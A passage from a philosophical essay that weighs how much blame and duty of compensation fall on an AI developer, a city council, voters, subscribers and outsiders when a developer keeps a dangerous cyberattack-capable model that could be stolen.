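But Lepora and Goodin think that an act of complicity is wrong in one respect and that other reasons can still justify it. A university can consistently keep its computers, because it can't teach without them, and give up a chatbot that adds little to its courses. For each, it would have to weigh how bad the wrong is, how much the university contributes to it, what the university gains and how easily it could find a substitute. De Fine Licht could reply that students now need AI nearly as much as they need computers, and he does argue that bans hurt the weakest students most. That may well be true, but it would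 justify the university's complicity rather than remove it, and he himself says that universities plausibly have a responsibility to work against exploitation.

His reply that the wrongs are not an essential part of AI also works better for some people than for others. The council can't use it, because the developer can't build the city's defence without a model that can attack. The subscriber can, because a chatbot that writes emails doesn't need a model that breaks into power stations. But then she could probably get her emails written by a company that doesn't have such a model. Switching would also be easier for her than for a university, since cancelling takes ten seconds, according to Bregman, whereas a university could not replace its computers in ten years.

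## How much responsibility remains and what it requires

How much responsibility a person bears depends partly on how easily she could have stopped contributing. Nick sets four conditions for responsibility. The person must have helped bring about the wrong, and done so voluntarily. She must have known, or been able to find out, where her action might lead, and she must have the mental capacity to understand her part in it. She is not responsible at all if she completely fails any one of these conditions, and she is less responsible if she meets all four but some only weakly.

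Young children and adults with severe learning disabilities lack the mental capacity to share responsibility. Teenagers are harder to judge. Nick cites psychological research suggesting that older teenagers reason about abstract problems as well as adults do, but give in to their friends more easily. A 16-year-old who pays for a chatbot because everyone in her class has one is therefore responsible for her choice, but less so than her parents would be for the same choice.

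### Not knowing

Before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, an ordinary Claude subscriber had no way of knowing about it. By the summer she could read in the newspapers what it could do. The risk that somebody will steal such a model is much harder to learn about. Under California's SB 53, a diligent subscriber can read what a company promises, but she can't check whether the company keeps them.

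How much a person ought to find out depends on what she contributes and how easily she can get an answer. Someone who pays 240 dollars a year might reasonably spend a few minutes reading about the company. A hospital group buying 10,000 licences has lawyers and security staff, and it can refuse to sign until the developer answers its questions.

Ignorance does not excuse people who choose not to know. A subscriber who rarely follows technology news has a better excuse than one who skips every article about the developer because she suspects she would feel obliged to cancel.

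Nick goes further and argues that even unavoidable ignorance does not fully excuse citizens. They live under and benefit from a system that lets officials act without their knowledge, and they should realise that officials will sometimes use dirty means. They must therefore bear the risk of what officials do in secret.

This argument gives citizens a good reason to help pay for secret wrongs, as Polish taxpayers did after the CIA prison case. It supports blaming them less well, because blame requires that a person knew, or should have known, where her action would lead. A vague awareness that governments keep secrets can't meet that condition. If it did, nearly every adult would be culpable for any secret wrongs found in the archives 50 years from now.

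### Having no affordable way out

A citizen who pays her taxes only to avoid prison doesn't seem to contribute voluntarily. Nick accepts Hume's ship argument that staying in a country does not show consent, and looks for a different link between citizens and their state. John Horton compares the state to a family, in which people have obligations to siblings they did not choose.

Massimo Renzo adds that a person can voluntarily occupy a role she never chose. Over the years she works out how citizenship fits with the rest of her life, and she may come to see it as part of who she is. Renzo calls such membership "quasi-voluntary". For Nick, someone who has embraced her membership has also voluntarily taken on what comes with it, including taxes. The same goes for most people who have never thought about their membership, because they could have. A single parent who works several jobs and has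 no time to think about politics is an exception.

This explains why a citizen might have obligations better than it explains why she might be to blame. A woman can feel thoroughly French and still pay for a war she hates only because the tax office would otherwise take the money from her wages. Embracing being French doesn't mean she has embraced the payment. The test also gives an awkward result for protesters, who often object to what their city does because they think of it as theirs. A resident who marches against the council's contract probably identifies with the city more than a neighbour who doesn't care what the council does, so on Renzo's view her membership would be more voluntary than the neighbour's.

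Most people who pay for a chatbot don't identify with the company that makes it, but they can cancel, so their payments are voluntary in the ordinary sense. AI that somebody else has chosen is harder to avoid. A nurse whose hospital uses an AI system to write up patients' notes might have to give up her job to avoid it, and a man whose benefits office answers letters with a chatbot might have to give up his benefits. Neither can avoid the system without a serious loss, so neither is to blame for using it. The hospital and the benefits office chose these systems, and they can usually find another supplier.

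A freelance designer who would lose a tenth of her income without AI can still choose to give it up, so the loss reduces her responsibility but doesn't remove it.

### Having protested

Nick doubts that people can escape responsibility just by voting against a government and complaining about it. Someone who wants to renounce her membership has to do so through her actions as well as her words. The model is Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who opposed the Nazis from the beginning. He could have stayed abroad, but he went back, joined the resistance and helped Jews to escape, and the regime executed him. Although he lived in Germany, it would be absurd to hold him partly responsible for what the Nazis did.

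Most people could not do what Bonhoeffer did, so Nick asks them to use up a large share of whatever means they have. A cleaner with two jobs would have to do much less than a rich newspaper columnist. Nearly everyone falls short of this standard, including Nick when shopping. A person who votes for parties that want to restrain capitalism, but still buys from multinationals that treat their workers badly, keeps some responsibility for the system.

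Bonhoeffer is the wrong model for most protesters, because he rejected a whole regime and they usually object to one policy of a government they otherwise accept. A woman who opposes a council contract has no reason to renounce the city's schools and fire brigade. What she contributed to the contract is a better measure of her connection to it than how much time and money she has spent on protest. If she voted against the council and gave it nothing but her taxes, she has very little to make up for. But if she owns a million dollars' worth of the developer's shares, joining a march against it doesn't cancel out that investment.

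Nick worries that if people could easily shed responsibility, nobody might be left to answer for serious wrongs. But the officials who ordered the wrongs would still have to answer for them, as would the people who knowingly supported those officials.

### Equal shares or degrees

If de Wijze is right that responsibility falls equally on all citizens, none of these excuses reduces anyone's share. But he rejects Martin Hollis's view that the public's hands are as dirty as the politician's, because the politician makes the choice and is closer to the act. Nick agrees, and gives the example of a bank robber who loses his temper and shoots a hostage. The man who supplied the gang's guns is also responsible for the death, but less so than the robber.

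The same reasons make some citizens more responsible than others. If being close to a decision makes a politician more responsible than a voter, it also makes the politician's biggest donor more responsible than a woman who marched against him. De Wijze needs to explain why closeness matters in the first comparison but not the second.

Equal shares do have a practical advantage. Ballots are secret, and after a disaster many supporters would remember having had doubts. If a city had to establish what each of its million residents had thought before compensating anyone, it would never pay. This is a good reason to divide the bill equally, but not to blame everyone equally, because we can blame the people whose conduct we know about without blaming the rest.

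### Paying for the harm

Suppose a thief uses the stolen model to kill 500 people abroad, and a court sets compensation at $1 million for each death. The developer should pay first, because it decided to run the risk, and then the council, because it ordered the defence. If the developer went bankrupt and the council had to pay the full $500 million, each of the city's residents would owe $500.

In 2014 de Wijze left open whether citizens who share their leaders' dirty hands also owe the victims something. He later concluded that, as accessories, they must contribute to reparations. Nick reports that Neil Levy thinks society should compensate the victims in the name of all its citizens.

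A duty to pay needs less proof of fault than a punishment does. In *Reparative Justice* (2018), Erin Kelly argues that weaker kinds of fault can justify the burdens of repair when those burdens are lighter than criminal punishment. A tax of 500 dollars, spread over several years, is a much lighter burden than prison, so the city could fairly impose it without first finding out who had paid attention during the election campaign.

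The city could also buy insurance before anything happened. The expected loss is 0.5 deaths a year, or 500,000 dollars, which comes to 50 cents per resident. An insurer would charge more, since it would need enough money to pay the full 500 million dollars even if the theft came in the first year. But the families of the dead would not have to rely on the developer's bank balance, or on the goodwill of a council they can't vote for.

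### Benefiting without being to blame

The protester might resent paying 500 dollars for a disaster she tried to prevent. Some philosophers think she could owe it without being to blame. Butt's *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* defends the "beneficiary pays" principle, which holds that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice because they benefited from it, even if they never sought the benefit. If a thief gives a stolen bicycle to a friend who doesn't know it was stolen, the friend has done nothing wrong, but he should return it when its owner turns up.

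The bicycle is an easy case because the friend can return it. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry point out in *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014) that returning a benefit is often impossible. Residents can't return a year in which nobody died in a cyberattack. For cases where giving up the benefit is impossible or would not cover the loss, Goodin and Barry discuss ways of sharing the cost, including a contribution from public funds.

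On one version of the principle, a beneficiary never owes more than her benefit was worth. Suppose the protester's share of the bill is 500 dollars and she values her protection at 50 dollars a year. If the theft happens after ten years, her protection has been worth 500 dollars and she owes her full share. If it happens after two years, she owes only 100 dollars, and the other 400 must come from somewhere else.

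Other philosophers think the principle asks too much of innocent people. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that benefiting creates a strong duty to give up the benefit only if some further factor is present. Barry and Wiens propose one such factor in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. They think an innocent beneficiary owes the victims a special duty only if taking and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. The friend sustains the harm by keeping the bicycle from its owner. The protester's safety does not keep anyone in danger, because the developer would go on storing the model even if she moved away, so on this view she owes the victims nothing special as a beneficiary. The city as a whole differs because each time it renews the contract, it gives the developer a reason to keep the model.

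People who can't avoid a benefit may still do wrong in how they use it. *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* argues that such people are not innocent if they intend, in certain ways, to gain from the wrong. A resident who knew about the danger abroad and built a business on the city's reputation for safety might fit this description, but her neighbours who just lived there would not.

Sometimes no victims are left to compensate. An essay on the blog Practical Ethics describes a hypothetical regime that wipes out an entire ethnic group, melts down their belongings and gives the gold to another group. The duty to compensate victims can't explain why keeping the gold would be wrong, so the essay distinguishes that duty from a duty not to benefit from injustice. If the thief's attack killed whole families, the city could spend the compensation it would have owed them on protecting other people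 abroad.

### Obligations and forgiveness without fault

Many ordinary responsibilities are for results, not just effort. *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) gives the examples of parents, who have to make sure their children eat, and a ship's captain, who has to get everyone on board safely to port. Roadevin would hold leaders with dirty hands to their obligations without blaming them, but thinks citizens should still express disapproval of what the leaders did. Roadevin also adds the idea of "no-fault forgiveness".

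This idea would suit a councillor who had no better option and now has to explain herself and compensate the victims. Residents can forgive her for what she did to them, such as hiding the contract, but only the people abroad can forgive her for endangering them. The idea fits the developer less well, because a company with safer options is at fault for ignoring them.

### Pressing for safeguards or withdrawing support

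People who share responsibility for the risk should help to reduce it before any theft occurs, and withdrawing support may not be enough. Nick imagines a gang member who walks away halfway through a beating without helping the victim or calling the police. He still owes the victim some help. A subscriber who quietly cancels has done something far less serious, but she also leaves the outsider as exposed as before.

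How much a person should do depends on her influence as well as her responsibility. The council can refuse to renew the contract unless the developer guards the model better, admits independent inspectors and pays into a compensation fund. The supporter can tell her councillors that she wants these terms, and they have a reason to listen because they need her vote. The subscriber has much less influence, but switching is so easy for her that even a small share of responsibility is a good reason to switch, provided she can find a company that doesn't keep such a model.

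Leaving in public can achieve more than leaving quietly. Nick describes a doctoral student who gave up a fully funded place at Cambridge University because of the structural racism she encountered there. Her published statement caused much debate. The QuitGPT boycott relied on the same effect. But having once paid for help with her emails doesn't oblige a subscriber to spend her life campaigning for the outsider.

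### Whether the implicated can still blame the developer

If citizens share their leaders' dirty hands, they may be hypocrites when they condemn those leaders. Nick reports several versions of this worry. Levy thinks that citizens have no grounds for holding a politician liable if she acted for them and they share her dirty hands. Tamar Meisels says it is wrong to punish a leader for doing what we would have wanted him to do. Bellamy thinks hypocrisy lets citizens abandon the politician and claim to be morally better.

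Someone who asked for what the developer did, such as a supporter who told a public meeting that danger to foreigners was not her concern, loses the standing to complain about the risk she accepted, but not about any risk beyond it. If the developer had secretly guarded the model so badly that the yearly chance of theft was 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 1,000, she could blame the developer for that.

A complaint can be true even if the person making it has lost the standing to blame. A burglar who testifies against the man who planned the burglary may be a hypocrite, but the court can still convict on his evidence. Voters who share some responsibility can likewise demand an inquiry. Nick cites S. L. Sutherland's argument that leaders who never have to account for dirty hands turn the public into a passive crowd. An inquiry should examine what the voters knew as well as what the leaders did.

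Levy also argues that leaders with dirty hands are blameless because they could not have avoided violating some moral value. Even if he is right about leaders, this doesn't excuse a developer that could have waited. The people abroad asked for nothing, and despite these arguments they can still blame everyone who knowingly put them at risk.

### Shifting the blame to users

Talk of shared responsibility could be very convenient for developers. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue that moralising about individual use of AI draws attention away from companies and governments. They compare fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video to critics who attacked the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles.

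Companies can encourage this shift of responsibility to users. ChatGPT carries a short warning that it can make mistakes, which leaves users to check its answers, although Maitra and colleagues say that such systems are designed to sound confident. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. Sam Altman remarked that being polite to a chatbot wastes computing power, and researchers later calculated the energy used by thanking one. But companies decide how large to make their models and where to build their data centres.

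A developer could not reduce its own blame by blaming its users, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. But this does not fully answer Maitra and colleagues, who are worried about attention. Newspapers and parliaments can deal with only so many issues, so debating whether students should feel guilty for using a chatbot leaves less time for a law on securing models.

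Maitra and colleagues' evidence that blaming individuals crowds out political action comes mainly from research on climate debates, and it may not apply to AI. Personal responsibility and political action can also support each other, as when people cancel their subscriptions to protest a company's political deals. Maitra and colleagues allow for this. They value individual restraint, accept that users bear some responsibility, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI. But they say we should stop expecting users to fix problems that only companies and governments can fix.

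It makes sense to concentrate on companies because they have much more control than the public. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games. They hold an AI company morally responsible when using its chatbot leads to harm, because the company keeps some control over the chatbot after release and can monitor how people use it. The company is responsible, in their view, even though it can't perfectly control what the chatbot writes. A developer has even more control over an attack model that it never releases, and the public has almost none.

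People inside companies can also try to deny responsibility by saying that too many colleagues took part for any one of them to be answerable. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) rejects this excuse for AI engineers, but adds that they often lack a professional community that could examine their choices. Individual conscience is therefore not enough, and engineers also need somewhere to report a model they think is poorly safeguarded.

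### What 272 experts thought

Experts also place most of the responsibility on companies and governments. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to cyberattacks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

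The experts rated how responsible each group was for addressing a risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). They also rated how vulnerable each group was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The table gives the usual range of the median ratings.

| Group | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| AI users | at most 3 | 4–5 |
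| Other affected people | 2–3 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 to 5 for responsibility. The figure for users is uncertain because Saeri and colleagues give "moderate", or 3, as the highest rating users received in their results, but later describe users' responsibility as moderate to high across many risks.

These ratings are good evidence that specialists expect developers and governments to do most of the work of addressing AI risk. They are weaker evidence of what AI experts in general believe, because people who volunteer for a survey on that risk may be unusually worried about it, and 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America.

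The experts' ratings also don't show who is to blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (how far a group should take the lead in addressing the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). A fire brigade would rate highly on the first two for a fire it did not start. Causal influence is closer to blame, but the experts gave one rating for all three, so nobody can separate it from the others.

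A rating of 2 or 3 for affected people makes sense if it means that they should install security updates and be wary of strange emails. As a measure of blame, it would make them partly culpable for dangers that others impose on them. Even a perfect measure of each group's blame would not show what a particular user had done. Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, which means that more data would not resolve them.

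### Degrees and duties in the city

The developer bears the most blame for the risk to people abroad because it built the model and decides how to guard it. The councillors come next if they knew about the danger when they signed the contract.

The supporter is less to blame than any councillor. If the council published the risk and she voted for it anyway, she is slightly to blame, and somewhat more so if she urged the council to ignore the danger. If the council hid the risk, she is not to blame. Nick would still give her a small share for helping to sustain a system that allows such secrets, and Hobbes would call her an author of the contract either way. Once she knows, she should press for better safeguards, and after a theft she should pay her part of the compensation without complaint.

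The accounts disagree most about the protester. De Wijze gives her the same share as the supporter. On Nick's account, she keeps a small share unless she has used up most of her means of resisting. If blame depends on what a person knowingly contributed to the contract, she has none. She may still have to pay 500 dollars after a theft, because a city can't run a compensation scheme that exempts everyone who voted the other way. Butt's principle could give her a further reason to pay, but Barry and Wiens probably wouldn't count her safety as a reason. She keeps her full standing to blame the council.

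The subscriber is not to blame as long as she could not have known about the attack model. If she learns about it and keeps paying, Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit to a very small degree, while Kutz would probably not, because she doesn't share the company's aims. She should switch if she can do so without much expense or trouble. She owes the victims no separate payment, since the developer can compensate them from its customers' fees.

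The outsider bears no responsibility. If she ignored a security update and the thief got into her computer that way, she was careless with her own safety, but the developer is no less to blame. She is entitled to know about the risk while there is still time to reduce it, and her family is entitled to compensation if she is killed.
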